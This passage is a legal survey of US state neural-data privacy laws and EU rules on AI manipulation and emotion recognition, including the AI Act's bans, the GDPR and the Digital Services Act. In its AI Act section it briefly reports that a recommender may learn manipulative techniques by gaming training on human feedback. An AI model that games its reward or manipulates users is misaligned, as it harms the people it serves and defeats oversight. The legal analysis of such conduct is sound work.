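Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) is the oldest of these laws and the hardest to interpret. It defines neural data broadly, as information from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system that a device can process. But its list of sensitive data covers neural data only indirectly, through "biological data". The act defines biological data as measurements of the body that a company uses, or intends to use, "for identification purposes", and says that this "includes neural data".

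Victory concludes that neural data therefore counts only when a company uses it for identification, which would leave out most consumer products. But the law firm Hunton points out in *Colorado Amends Privacy Act with H.B. 1058* that the definition of neural data contains no such condition, so the added sentence may bring in all neural data. The narrower reading fits the structure of the definitions better, since a subcategory normally has to meet the conditions of its category, but the broader one fits the legislators' stated purpose. They found that neural data "always contains sensitive information" that may link it to a person, which suggests that they saw all of it as identifying.

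California avoids this problem but excludes data "inferred from nonneural information", so coverage depends on the source of an estimate. An estimate of a viewer's excitement should count as neural data if an app calculates it from EEG, but the same estimate does not count if the app calculates it from a video of the viewer's face. Heart rate is harder to classify, because nerves control the heart but an optical sensor on the wrist measures blood flow.

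Montana's *SB 163* (2025) is more explicit, excluding information about the "downstream physical effects" of neural activity, such as pupil dilation, motor activity and breathing rate. These are only examples, so the law probably excludes heart rate and skin conductance too. A wristband that reads muscle signals is a borderline case because it records motor activity, but the act covers information from any device that can record the response of the peripheral nervous system.

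The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 25-113* (2025) covers only measurements of the central nervous system. A separate 2025 bill, *Substitute Bill No. 1356* (LegiPlex), would have included the peripheral nervous system. Under the enacted law, EEG is neural data, while pulse, sweat and muscle signals are not. A single recording can contain both covered and uncovered signals, as with the EEG earpiece that also picked up jaw clenches.

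Connecticut's wording also leaves some doubt about whether scores calculated from EEG count as neural data. They probably do, because the act covers "any information" generated by measuring the central nervous system. But the act treats biometric data "or information derived therefrom" as sensitive and does not repeat those words for neural data, so a company could argue that derived information, such as a focus score, is not covered.

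Delaware has the broadest rule on inferences. The state's announcement, Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026), explains that an inference from other data becomes sensitive when it is "used to reveal or identify" a sensitive category. If a company inferred from someone's viewing history that they had depression, the inference would be sensitive because health conditions are on the list. Excitement is not listed, so an estimate of excitement from a pulse reading would qualify only if a court accepted that it revealed neural data. That would be hard to argue when nobody has measured any neural activity.

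States excluded other body signals partly for political reasons. The Neurorights Foundation advises states not to protect data inferred from nonneural sensors in the same bill, and reports that the first four states all considered including such data and rejected the idea. It argues that this data is much less sensitive than neural data, and that each kind has its own industry ready to oppose the bill. In June 2025 the American Medical Association's policy-making body also opposed widening the definition to include it, because it considers such data a distinct category with its own regulatory needs.

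Legislators also had a practical reason to limit the definition of neural data. Victory notes that typing involves signals from the brain to the hands, so a very broad definition could make every keystroke sensitive data. But the exclusions let a company that wants to optimize for excitement avoid most of these rules by measuring it with a watch or camera instead of an EEG headset.

### Which companies the laws cover

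The privacy laws of Colorado and California apply mainly to companies with many customers or high revenues. *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025* (Spivack and Victory, 2025) sets out the thresholds, which many makers of brain-sensing devices would not reach. Neurable relies on this point in its privacy policy.

Since July 2026, Connecticut's law has applied to businesses of any size that handle residents' sensitive data, with exceptions for some types of organization. A start-up that sells EEG headphones to people in Connecticut and keeps their recordings must comply. Vermont's S.71 will set a low minimum of 3,000 residents, according to Koley Jessen's *Vermont Becomes 24th State to Enact Comprehensive Consumer Privacy Law* (2026). Vermont has only about 650,000 people, so a niche product might still fall below that minimum.

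Montana's law may not cover the neurotechnology industry at all. The legislature added neurotechnology data to the duties in its Genetic Information Privacy Act but left the definition of "entity" unchanged. An entity is still an organization that offers genetic tests to consumers or collects, uses or analyzes genetic data, and a company that makes neurotechnology headbands does neither. Victory suggests that lawmakers may have carried the definition over by mistake.

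Other parts of the act support that explanation. The act still defines "express consent" as agreement to the use of genetic data. It also requires an entity to describe how it uses the neurotechnology data it collects "through the entity's genetic testing product or service", though genetic tests do not collect such data. A court might read the act broadly to give the amendment some effect, since otherwise it would bind only the rare company that handled both DNA and brain recordings. But the wording is clear enough to give a headband maker a strong defense.

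Sources disagree about when and how Montana's bill became law. Cooley's *Montana on the Brain* (2025) reports that it became law on 2 May after the governor let ten days pass without signing it, whereas the Neurorights Foundation reports that he signed it on 1 May.

Most of these laws protect people as consumers, not as workers. Connecticut's law and Vermont's S.71 both exclude someone acting as an employee from the definition of a consumer. An employee whose company requires an attention-tracking headband would therefore get little help from either.

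Another gap is de-identified data, which Connecticut does not treat as personal data if nobody could reasonably link it to a person and the company publicly commits not to try. If Interaxon's removal of names and email addresses would count as de-identification, a company could train a model the same way in Connecticut without consent. Colorado's finding that neural data always contains information that may link it to a person is a reason to think it would not count, as are the experiments in which researchers recognized people from their EEG. Regulators in the two states could reach opposite conclusions about the same recordings.

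### What companies have to do

California gives people a right to tell a company to limit its use of their sensitive data, including neural data, but does not require companies to ask before they use neural data. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) restrict this right.

The right applies only when a company collects or processes the data to infer characteristics about a person. An estimate of someone's personality or intelligence would qualify. A reading of how much they are enjoying a video at that moment is a less clear case, because a company could argue that it describes the video.

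The regulations also list uses that people cannot limit, including providing the service that an average customer would reasonably expect and improving a service or device. If a company advertises an app that picks videos using brain waves, its customers would expect the app to use their brain data that way. Retraining the recommender on their reactions could count as an improvement. Both uses must be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" for their purpose, but the company chooses that purpose.

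California is stricter about using data for new purposes. A company needs consent to use personal data in a way that neither fits people's reasonable expectations nor is compatible with the context in which it collected the data. The regulations give the example of a flashlight app that collects its user's location. By the same reasoning, a company that sells a sleep-tracking headband would probably need consent before using the recordings to choose advertisements.

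The privacy agency's regulations also define "physical or biological identification or profiling" to include analyzing a person's voice, facial expression or gestures to infer emotion. However, the definition of sensitive information does not include facial expressions as such, so people have no general right to limit their use. A feed is also unlikely to make a "significant decision" under the regulations, a term that covers lending, housing, education, employment and health care, and expressly excludes advertising.

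The other states rely on consent. Colorado requires companies to get it before processing sensitive data. According to Spivack and Victory, if a person withdraws consent, the company must delete the data, permanently anonymize it, or make it inaccessible within a reasonable time. It must also ask for consent again if the person has not interacted with the company for 24 months. Connecticut's act gives companies 15 days to stop processing data after a person withdraws consent. It also rules out consent obtained through general terms of use or a manipulative interface, a rule that resembles the Chilean Supreme Court's view of Emotiv's terms.

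The Colorado and Montana legislatures found that people who agree to a narrow use of their neural data are unlikely to be fully aware of what they are sharing, and that people cannot choose which neural information to disclose. These findings support limiting what companies may do even with consent, but both laws still make consent the main safeguard. Neither law restricts manipulation, although both legislatures noted that neurotechnology can "manipulate brain activity".

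Connecticut, Vermont's S.71 and Delaware add a necessity test. Connecticut's wording is clumsy, but it most naturally means that processing sensitive data requires both consent and a reasonable need for the data. This could stop a company from collecting EEG that its product does not use. It is a much weaker limit on optimization, because the company measures necessity against its own stated purpose. A company whose stated purpose is to show people whatever excites them most would need to measure their excitement.

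The data protection assessment is the duty most likely to uncover such a purpose. In Connecticut, a company that processes sensitive data must document the benefits and weigh them against the risks to the consumer, considering what consumers would reasonably expect. The attorney general can demand the document in an investigation. An honest assessment of a feed driven by brain signals would have to describe what the company uses the signals for, and could consider whether users end up worse off. But the document stays confidential, and the section that mandates it does not require a company to stop if the risks outweigh the benefits. Delaware requires assessments only from organizations with data on at least 50,000 consumers.

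Some states also require companies to disclose AI training. Connecticut requires companies to state in their privacy notices whether they use personal data to train large language models. This rule would not have required Interaxon to disclose the training of its EEG model, which is not a language model. Koley Jessen describes Vermont's version as covering AI more generally, so it should apply to such a model if the company trains it on personal data.

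Delaware has the strictest rule on sales. Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* (2026) explains that a company may sell sensitive data only if doing so is strictly necessary for a product or service the customer has requested. The company must also give clear notice, get consent and keep a record of the consent for five years. Before disclosing personal data to another company, it must check that company's policies and security. These rules would make it difficult to run a business selling brain recordings, but they would not affect a company that kept the recordings and used them to tune its own feed.

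Montana's law makes the same distinction explicitly. An entity needs express consent to market to people based on their neurotechnology data, but the act excludes "customized content or offers" within the entity's own websites and apps from its definition of marketing. This exclusion appears beside a rule on third-party marketing and may apply only to that rule. If it applies generally, a company could use brain data to personalize a feed without the extra consent for marketing, though it would still need the initial consent to use the data.

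### Vermont's declaration of rights

Vermont is the only one of the six states to have put protection from manipulation into the operative text of a law. The final text of Vermont General Assembly's *H.814* (2026), now Act 101, recognizes that each person has six rights:

- mental and neural data privacy;
- freedom of thought;
- nondiscrimination in the development and use of neurotechnologies;
- the right to change a decision about neurotechnology, and to determine how to change it;
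- protection from neurotechnological interventions of the mind, and from unauthorized access to or manipulation of brain activity;
- protection from unauthorized neurotechnological changes to mental functions that are critical to personality.

The fifth right is arguably broad enough to cover a feed that learns to excite its users by raising an EEG signal, since the feed would be manipulating the brain activity that the signal measures. But the act does not define manipulation, brain activity or neurotechnology. It also does not prohibit any conduct, set a penalty, or expressly give anyone a right to sue. Instead, it directs the state's Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council to recommend protections and definitions by 15 January 2027.

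The Vermont General Assembly had started with a much more demanding bill. As introduced, H.814 required written informed consent before anyone collected, recorded or shared neural data from a brain-computer interface. If a person withdrew consent, the company had ten days to destroy the recordings. The bill set civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and let consumers use the remedies in Vermont's consumer protection law.

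The original bill also restricted "consciousness bypass", which it defined as using neurotechnology to manipulate brain activity "by applying electrical or optical stimuli" without the person's conscious awareness. A manufacturer could not allow its brain-computer interface to bypass someone's conscious decision making without specific written consent for every category of action the device performed, and consent obtained through a bypass did not count.

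This was the closest any of these states came to regulating what a device does to a person's mind, but it would probably not have covered a video feed. The bill defined neurotechnology as methods and instruments that connect technical components directly to the nervous system, which fits electrodes or light aimed at neurons much better than a phone, though a lawyer might call a video an optical stimulus because a screen emits light. To count as a brain-computer interface, a device had to let its user interact with a computer "by means of brain activity only", so headphones that record EEG while the user taps and scrolls might not qualify.

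The rule on manufacturers was slightly broader than the definition of consciousness bypass. It covered any use of the interface to "bypass the conscious decision making" of a person and did not mention electrical or optical stimuli. It might have applied to a feed that a person controlled entirely by brain activity, if the feed exploited reactions they were unaware of, though the heading and the definition suggest that the drafters had direct stimulation in mind.

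Another part of the original bill came closer to regulating a system's objective. It offered suppliers of mental health chatbots a defense in certain legal actions if they followed a detailed safety policy. Among other things, the policy had to put users' mental health and safety ahead of "engagement metrics or profit". This would have encouraged companies to consider what their systems were built to increase, whatever data the systems used, but it applied only to chatbots that offered something like therapy.

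None of these provisions became law. Vermont General Assembly's *H.814 (Act 101)* (2026), a record of the bill's progress, lists hearings in the House health committee between 20 February and 10 March 2026. Witnesses included the Neurorights Foundation, doctors, social workers, psychologists, the state's AI officials and the attorney general's office. The House then passed a replacement text without the definitions, the consent rules, the limits on consciousness bypass, the penalties or the chatbot rules. It also replaced a right to "cognitive liberty" with the right to nondiscrimination. The governor approved the act on 18 May. Neither text explains why legislators removed the provisions, but they asked the advisory council to propose definitions, which suggests that they had postponed the question.

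A month later, on 16 June, Vermont's governor signed a separate law with enforceable rules on neural data, S.71, the Vermont Data Privacy and Online Surveillance Act. It classifies neural data from the central nervous system as sensitive and imposes duties much like Connecticut's. Its rules on neural data do not mention manipulation, and Vermont's right against manipulation will have no enforcement of its own.

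### Bills in other states

State legislators continue to propose neural-data laws. Cooley (2026) counted nine bills in six states during the first six weeks of 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* (2026), published in March, found that most shared familiar features such as notice, consent, limits on using data for new purposes and a right to withdraw. It described Vermont's restrictions on bypassing conscious decisions as an outlier.

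A few of the bills restricted uses of neural data more directly:

- **Alabama's HB 263** would have barred companies from marketing to people based on their neural data, though another clause allowed some other uses after notice and a chance to object.
- **California's AB 1883** would stop employers from using workplace surveillance tools that recognize emotions or collect neural data. Unlike most of the enacted laws, it would ban a use outright instead of asking for consent, and it would cover faces as well as brains.
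- **Illinois's SB 2994** copies much of Montana's law but corrects the apparent mistake, by defining an entity as one that sells neurotechnology or handles neurotechnology data. People could sue for at least $2,500 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional or reckless one.
- **Illinois's HB 5179** would require companies to disclose the health and safety risks of a neural device before anyone used it to monitor or manipulate a person's neural data.

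California's SB 44, which covered neural data from brain-computer interfaces, failed on 2 February 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB44*. Two days later, a Virginia subcommittee set aside HB 654, which would have treated neural data as biometric data. By July, none of the bills in Alabama, Illinois, New York or Virginia had become law. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (2026) counted laws in five states, with Delaware's still awaiting the governor's signature.

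### Federal law

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main federal authority over consumer neural data. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that these can include how companies collect, use and share neural data. The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires some companies to report breaches of health information, is also likely to apply. But the FTC cannot directly regulate medical devices, which the Food and Drug Administration oversees, and it has to apply the tests for unfairness and deception case by case.

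Deception is the easier charge to bring against a company that misuses brain data. If a company promises not to train AI on its users' recordings and then does so, the FTC can compare the promise with the practice. The FTC can also seek strong remedies, as in 2021, when it required Everalbum, a photo app developer, to delete facial recognition models it had built with users' pictures. A similar order could require a headband maker to delete both its users' brain recordings and a model trained on them.

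Unfairness is more relevant to optimization, because the legal test does not depend on the type of data used. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. In principle, this could cover a feed that harmed people by learning what excited them, whether it used EEG, heart rate or clicks. The injury would be hard to prove. The longest experiments on existing feeds found no significant change in reported wellbeing, and a lawyer would need much stronger evidence about the particular product. The company would also argue that users who knew about the sensor could reasonably have avoided the harm by taking it off.

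The three senators who asked the FTC to investigate neurotechnology companies in 2025 also introduced the Management of Individuals' Neural Data (MIND) Act that September. As introduced, the bill would direct the FTC to study neural data and recommend how Congress should regulate it. The study would also cover related data that can reveal a person's mental state, such as heart rate and eye movements, making its scope wider than any of the state definitions. The bill would not itself restrict what companies do.

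Congress could also override the states. The American Privacy Rights Act, a 2024 House bill, would have replaced most state privacy laws with a national one, but it expired when that Congress ended. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. A similar ban would be a greater threat to a rule on what AI systems may optimize than to a general privacy law, because the House version exempted laws that treat AI like other technology.

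### Enforcement so far

The surveys by Cooley and Morrison Foerster mention no enforcement action under the neural-data provisions already in force. This is only weak evidence that nobody has brought a case, because both surveys mainly covered new bills and regulators may investigate without announcing it. Most of the laws are also very new. At the start of December 2026, Connecticut's had been in force for five months, and Delaware's and Vermont's had not yet taken effect, except for Vermont's declaration of rights.

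During the first 18 months of S.71, Vermont's attorney general will have to give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if the attorney general decides it can be fixed. A company can easily rewrite a consent form in 60 days, but it may be unable to remove people's recordings from a model it has already trained.

Who can enforce a law also affects which cases reach a court. In Chile, Girardi could take Emotiv to court himself, but under S.71, a headset owner in Vermont will have to persuade the attorney general to bring the case.

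## European and international rules on manipulation and emotion recognition

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited some manipulation by AI systems since February 2025. Unlike Vermont's right against manipulation, which carries no penalty, the ban is backed by fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It applies whatever signals a system uses, so it can cover clicks and heart rate as well as EEG. The ban doesn't rely on any special right over the brain, and Elizalde Carranza's *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* presents this approach as a move away from the neurorights debate.

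The ban also has a high threshold. Several other binding EU rules cover part of what it leaves out.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it addresses | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: harmful manipulation | Organizations that supply or use AI systems | The system's objective or its effect on behavior, if significant harm is likely | In force since February 2025 |
| AI Act: emotion inference at work and in education | The same, including employers and schools | The inference itself | In force since February 2025 |
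| AI Act: disclosure of emotion recognition | Organizations that use it | Whether people know about it | In force since August 2026 |
| AI Act: high-risk duties for emotion recognition | Mainly suppliers | Risks, and a record of what the system optimizes | Postponed to December 2027 |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organizations that handle personal data | The purpose for which they use the data | In force |
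| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Businesses that deal with consumers, through national laws | The effect on consumers' decisions | In force |
| Digital Services Act (DSA) | Online platforms, with extra duties for the largest | Interface design, how recommenders rank, and risks to wellbeing | In force |

### The ban on harmful manipulation

The ban is in Article 5(1)(a) of the Act, whose text the Council of the European Union published before its signature. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, break it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

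1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The objective or effect is to materially distort people's behavior. The distortion must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. That behavior causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to.

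The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but they show how the Commission interprets it.

The condition about the market is easy to meet. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that free products count as well as paid ones, and that "use" covers any moment after release. So if a recommender learns to manipulate people after launch, the company can't defend it by showing that it was harmless at launch.

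The Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, and the European Parliament pushed to add manipulative and deceptive ones. The addition matters for feeds because a recommended video is in plain view, whereas typical subliminal techniques are images flashed too briefly to notice or speech hidden under other sounds. However, the guidelines also describe subliminal influence more loosely, as influence whose workings or effects the person is unaware of. That might include visible clips chosen for hidden reasons.

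The guidelines define purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are designed to, or objectively aim to, influence behavior in a way that undermines a person's autonomy. One of their examples is a system that plays background audio or images to alter people's mood, such as by increasing their anxiety, until it influences their behavior enough to cause significant harm.

The Act's explanatory preamble (Recital 29) counts as manipulative some techniques that people know about but cannot control or resist. This partly answers the earlier objection that a guilt trip can work on someone who sees what is happening. It could also matter for bodily signals, which people cannot easily suppress.

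Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation. The guidelines say that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because it can "game" training on human feedback, and they cite the paper by Carroll, Chan and colleagues on defining manipulation. They exempt "merely incidental" manipulative behavior if the supplier has taken suitable precautions against reasonably likely significant harm. It is unclear how this exemption would apply to a system that manipulates only a small minority of its users. The supplier could call the behavior incidental, but that would be hard to accept if training produced the behavior because it raised the reward.

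An objective to distort behavior can belong to the supplier, the organization using the system, or the system itself, "within the implicit objectives it may pursue". The guidelines distinguish this from the system's "intended purpose", which is what the supplier says the product is for. A regulator could therefore examine what an app's training rewarded, even if the supplier describes the app as a relaxation aid.

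This rule comes closer than any other binding rule described so far to regulating what a system optimizes. But it covers the objective of distorting behavior, and a system rewarded for a viewer's excitement has a different objective. The regulator would have to connect the excitement to something the viewer then did.

It can do this by relying on the system's effect, without proving any objective. The effect need not have happened yet, but the guidelines require enough evidence that it is likely, based on scientific knowledge and the system's known influence in real life. For a feed driven by brain signals, such evidence is thin because nobody has run the long experiment needed to produce it.

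**Impaired decision.** Under the guidelines, an informed decision requires knowing the available options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may affect one's own behavior. Few users of any recommender know how it may affect them. Minor influence and lawful persuasion do not count as impairment. The European Commission bases its test on consumer law, which uses a practice's likely effect on an average person. When manipulation is highly personalized, regulators may instead consider its effect on specific individuals. Without that option, a system that exploited only the most susceptible users could pass the test.

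The Act also requires a decision, and a change in mood alone doesn't count as one. If an app makes someone more excitable over several months, their only decision is arguably to keep watching. In its 2021 guidance on consumer law, the Commission counted continuing to scroll through a feed as a decision that businesses may not unfairly distort. A regulator could apply that reading to the AI Act, but would still have to show harm.

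**Significant harm** can be physical, psychological or financial. Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. The guidelines note that psychological harm can build up slowly, such as when an AI companion makes users emotionally dependent on it. Short-lived, reversible effects may be less significant unless they happen often.

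This condition is probably the hardest to meet for an ordinary entertainment app. The experiments on feeds found brief changes in anger and no significant change in reported wellbeing. A product that made people slightly worse off every day might cause a great deal of harm in total. Scale counts under the guidelines, but the effect on each individual must always be significant. Suppliers are not responsible for harm from outside causes they could not reasonably foresee, such as events in a user's personal life, so a regulator would need to distinguish the effects of those causes from the effects of the app.

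The European Commission says the bans "should be interpreted narrowly" because they carry the highest fines. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* discusses what this means for personalized advertising, which the Commission's guidelines do not treat as inherently manipulative.

### How the Act treats brain interfaces

Recital 29 mentions machine-brain interfaces and virtual reality as technologies that could make manipulation easier, because they allow "a higher degree of control of what stimuli are presented". The recital addresses the stimuli a device delivers, but not a closed-loop system's ability to read the person's response and learn from it. As part of the preamble, it helps courts interpret Article 5 but imposes no duty.

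The guidelines' main example is a game that players control with a headset that detects brain activity. The AI secretly trains a player's brain to reveal sensitive information, such as bank details, which causes the player significant harm. Although the rule is about manipulation, the example still ends in a loss of data. The Commission adds that the ban does not target brain interfaces in general if they are designed safely and respect privacy and autonomy.

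The guidelines also mention "dream-hacking", or influencing what people dream about. In *Neurotechnologies Under The AI Act*, Bird & Bird doubts that any current use would meet the tests for distortion and harm, because the research is at an early stage and hard to reproduce outside a laboratory.

The neighboring ban in Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems from exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation, if this materially distorts behavior and significant harm is likely. A regulator does not have to identify a manipulative technique or show that anyone's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. The ban could help protect children from a feed that learned what held their attention. It would not help an adult whose only vulnerability was a nervous system that reacted strongly to provoking clips, because the guidelines exclude vulnerabilities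 outside the listed groups.

Direct stimulation of the brain falls under separate rules. *The new regulation of non-medical neurotechnologies in the European Union* (2024) describes two regulations from December 2022 that brought non-invasive brain stimulation devices sold for purposes such as gaming or wellbeing under medical device law. Makers of these devices must meet risk limits and may need certification before selling them. The rules address a product's effects on the brain, but only if it uses electrical currents or magnetic fields, so they don't cover a headset that only records EEG while its owner watches videos.

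### Emotion recognition

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. It defines biometric data as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics. The GDPR counts such data as biometric only if they allow or confirm unique identification, a condition the AI Act omits.

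EEG, pulse, skin conductance and facial expression should all qualify. European law avoids the distinction between central and peripheral nerves that complicates the US statutes. A company can't escape the definition by replacing a headset with a camera, but it might by inferring emotions from clicks or written text.

Recital 18 of the EU AI Act lists excitement, satisfaction and amusement among its examples of emotions, and these are the states an entertainment company would most want to measure. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Detecting a smile or a raised voice is not emotion recognition either, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. Headphones that report tiredness are therefore not an emotion recognition system, but they would become one if an update made them estimate enjoyment.

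Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. Recital 44 gives as reasons the intrusiveness of the technology and the imbalance of power between employers and workers, or schools and students. It also cites doubts about the science, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations.

The ban has an exception for medical and safety reasons, such as therapeutic use. A system that qualifies must still comply with data protection and employment law. A system that only detects a pilot's or driver's fatigue doesn't need the exception, because fatigue is not an emotion. Attention is harder to classify because the recital's examples don't include it, but under the Commission's guidelines, a school breaks the ban if it uses emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention. That would rule out at least some uses of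 the headbands that companies have supplied to classrooms.

Unlike the ban on manipulation, the ban on inferring emotions at work and in education requires no proof of harm, and consent does not lift it. It also prevents a closed loop, since an employer that may not estimate workers' feelings cannot reward a system for changing them. But it does not cover influence that requires no measurement, such as software that raises stress with constant alerts. Nor does it apply outside work and education, so companies may still infer the emotions of people watching videos at home.

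In those other settings, Article 50(3) requires an organization using emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it that the system is operating. The notice must be clear and must be given by the first interaction. The article does not require the organization to explain what it does with the estimates. A notice that an app "uses emotion recognition to personalize videos" might be enough, even if the app's real objective were to keep its users agitated.

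### Which duties apply now

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and delayed some of its deadlines, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amending act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, left the bans on manipulation and workplace emotion recognition in force. It also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The disclosure duty for emotion recognition has applied since 2 August 2026, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms.

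The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which include emotion recognition systems. From 2 December 2027, suppliers of emotion recognition systems will have to manage risks, document their systems and allow for human oversight. Annex IV of the Act requires the documentation to describe what the system is "designed to optimise for", the most explicit reference to a system's objective in any of the laws discussed here. Companies must write the objective down for regulators, but the requirement does not limit what the objective may be.

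A company that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting these duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. If a system keeps learning from its users, regulators will have to decide when the learning amounts to a significant change in design. The bans in Article 5 apply to both old and new systems.

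National authorities enforce most of the Act. Anyone with reason to suspect a violation can complain to them, so it is easier to start a case than in Vermont. The European Union has put the Commission's AI Office in charge of supervising AI systems built into very large platforms. The office can order companies to give it access to their systems and explain them, and it can inspect their premises, so an inspector could check what a feed's reward includes.

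### Data protection and consumer law

An AI system that the Act does not ban may still be unlawful under the GDPR, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out in the first part of its *Red Lines* series. The GDPR applies to any organization that handles the personal data of people in the EU while selling to them or monitoring their behavior there. Neither the GDPR nor Chile's new statute names brain data as sensitive, so under both it is unclear whether an EEG recording, or a score calculated from it, qualifies. However, the Court of Justice has held that data can be sensitive even when they reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly.

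The GDPR requires a specific and explicit purpose for every use of personal data, though it does not mention a system's objective. In a 2013 opinion on an earlier law with the same requirement, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that "improving users' experience" is usually too vague. A company that collected brain readings to "personalize your experience" might therefore have to say what the personalization was for. If it stated that the purpose was to increase excitement, it would have to justify that use under the GDPR's general rules on fairness and legal basis, which it probably could do with valid consent.

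As in Chile, people can refuse fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, but the choice of one video is unlikely to count.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive comes closer to regulating influence. It prohibits misleading and aggressive practices, as well as practices that fall short of professional standards and distort an average consumer's decisions. It does not require significant harm, so it can cover conduct below the AI Act's threshold, and it applies to decisions as small as continuing to scroll. The test is the effect on the consumer's decision, whatever data the business used. Like the AI Act, it applies only where a decision is affected, and does not protect a person's feelings or tastes for their own sake.

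### Platform rules

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms, such as social networks and video-sharing services, from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It does not require proof of harm. Its role is limited, however, because it does not apply to practices that the GDPR or the consumer directive already covers. It also addresses interface design, and it is unclear whether that includes choosing which video comes next.

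Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions which criteria matter most in recommending content to users, and why. A platform that ranked videos partly by heart rate would have to disclose this if heart rate were one of the main criteria. It is less clear whether the platform must also disclose the reward, since it could list viewing history and heart rate as criteria without mentioning that the system had learned to use both to maximize excitement. Small companies are exempt from both articles.

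Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. People can switch to that version, though the X experiment suggests that leaving an algorithm doesn't reverse the effects it has already had. The platforms must also assess whether their services, including recommenders, create serious risks to people's physical or mental wellbeing, and reduce those risks, if necessary by changing the algorithms.

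That last duty combines features missing elsewhere. It binds companies, covers any signal, concerns the effect on people rather than a single decision, and can lead to changes in the recommender itself. In February 2026, the Commission relied on these rules in its preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, and named the app's highly personalized recommender among the features at issue. But the duty concerns risks at the scale of a whole service, and it would not apply to a company as small as a start-up selling EEG earbuds with its own video app. The European Union has also made these assessments the starting point for scrutiny under the AI Act of AI systems built into very large platforms.

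The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which its work program scheduled for proposal in late 2026. The 2025 public consultation on the act covered manipulative interfaces, addictive design and personalization that exploits people's vulnerabilities. A rule on addictive design could limit what a recommender does to its users without requiring proof that it distorted their decisions. The act would not be binding until Parliament and the Council adopted it, which usually takes years.

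### International texts that do not bind companies

*From Data Privacy To Mental Privacy* (Debnath, 2026) reports that UNESCO's member states adopted the first global standard on the ethics of neurotechnology on 11 November 2025. The standard is a recommendation to governments to act through their own laws and policies, and it places no duty on headset makers.

The UNESCO text is broader than most of the statutes. It covers both neural data and other data that can indirectly reveal mental states, such as eye movements, so it addresses the switch from one sensor to another that the US definitions permit. It also calls for stricter regulation of products that may influence behavior or foster addiction. Because this concern is about effects on people, it would apply to a feed however its designers described the reward. Governments would still have to decide what counts as improper influence,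 which has been difficult everywhere else.

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an independent body that advises the Commission, came closest to describing the practice. Its statement of 8 September 2026, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, warns that systems combining AI with neurotechnology could infer hidden mental states, personalize influence and "shape cognition through continuous feedback loops". The group argues that policy must consider the whole infrastructure, including devices, models, cloud services and business practices, rather than focus narrowly on data governance.

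The group acknowledges that many of these abilities are unevenly developed, and wants regulation to be proportionate to both what exists and what is plausible. This approach fits the modest laboratory results so far. Looking at business practices would also lead regulators to ask what a company gains when a reading goes up. The statement is advisory, so the Commission does not have to follow it.

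The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a paper on neurodata in October 2026. LaCasse reports in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* that the paper draws on 16 neurotechnology firms in six countries. The firms sort their data into four kinds: physiological, non-physiological, "inferred" and ancillary, such as device metadata. Inferred data can include an AI model's conclusions about someone's emotions.

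The paper's recommendations to governments include clarifying how the law classifies neurodata and who is responsible for them, setting common standards, building secure ways to share data, and cooperating across borders. These measures would help a regulator trace a brain recording from a headband to a model, but they do not address what the model is then trained to do to people. Jared Genser of the Neurorights Foundation noticed that the companies reported dealing with medical device regulators, while almost none reported contact with data protection authorities. These authorities enforce the GDPR in Europe, so its requirement that data be collected for a specific purpose may have had little influence on these products so far.

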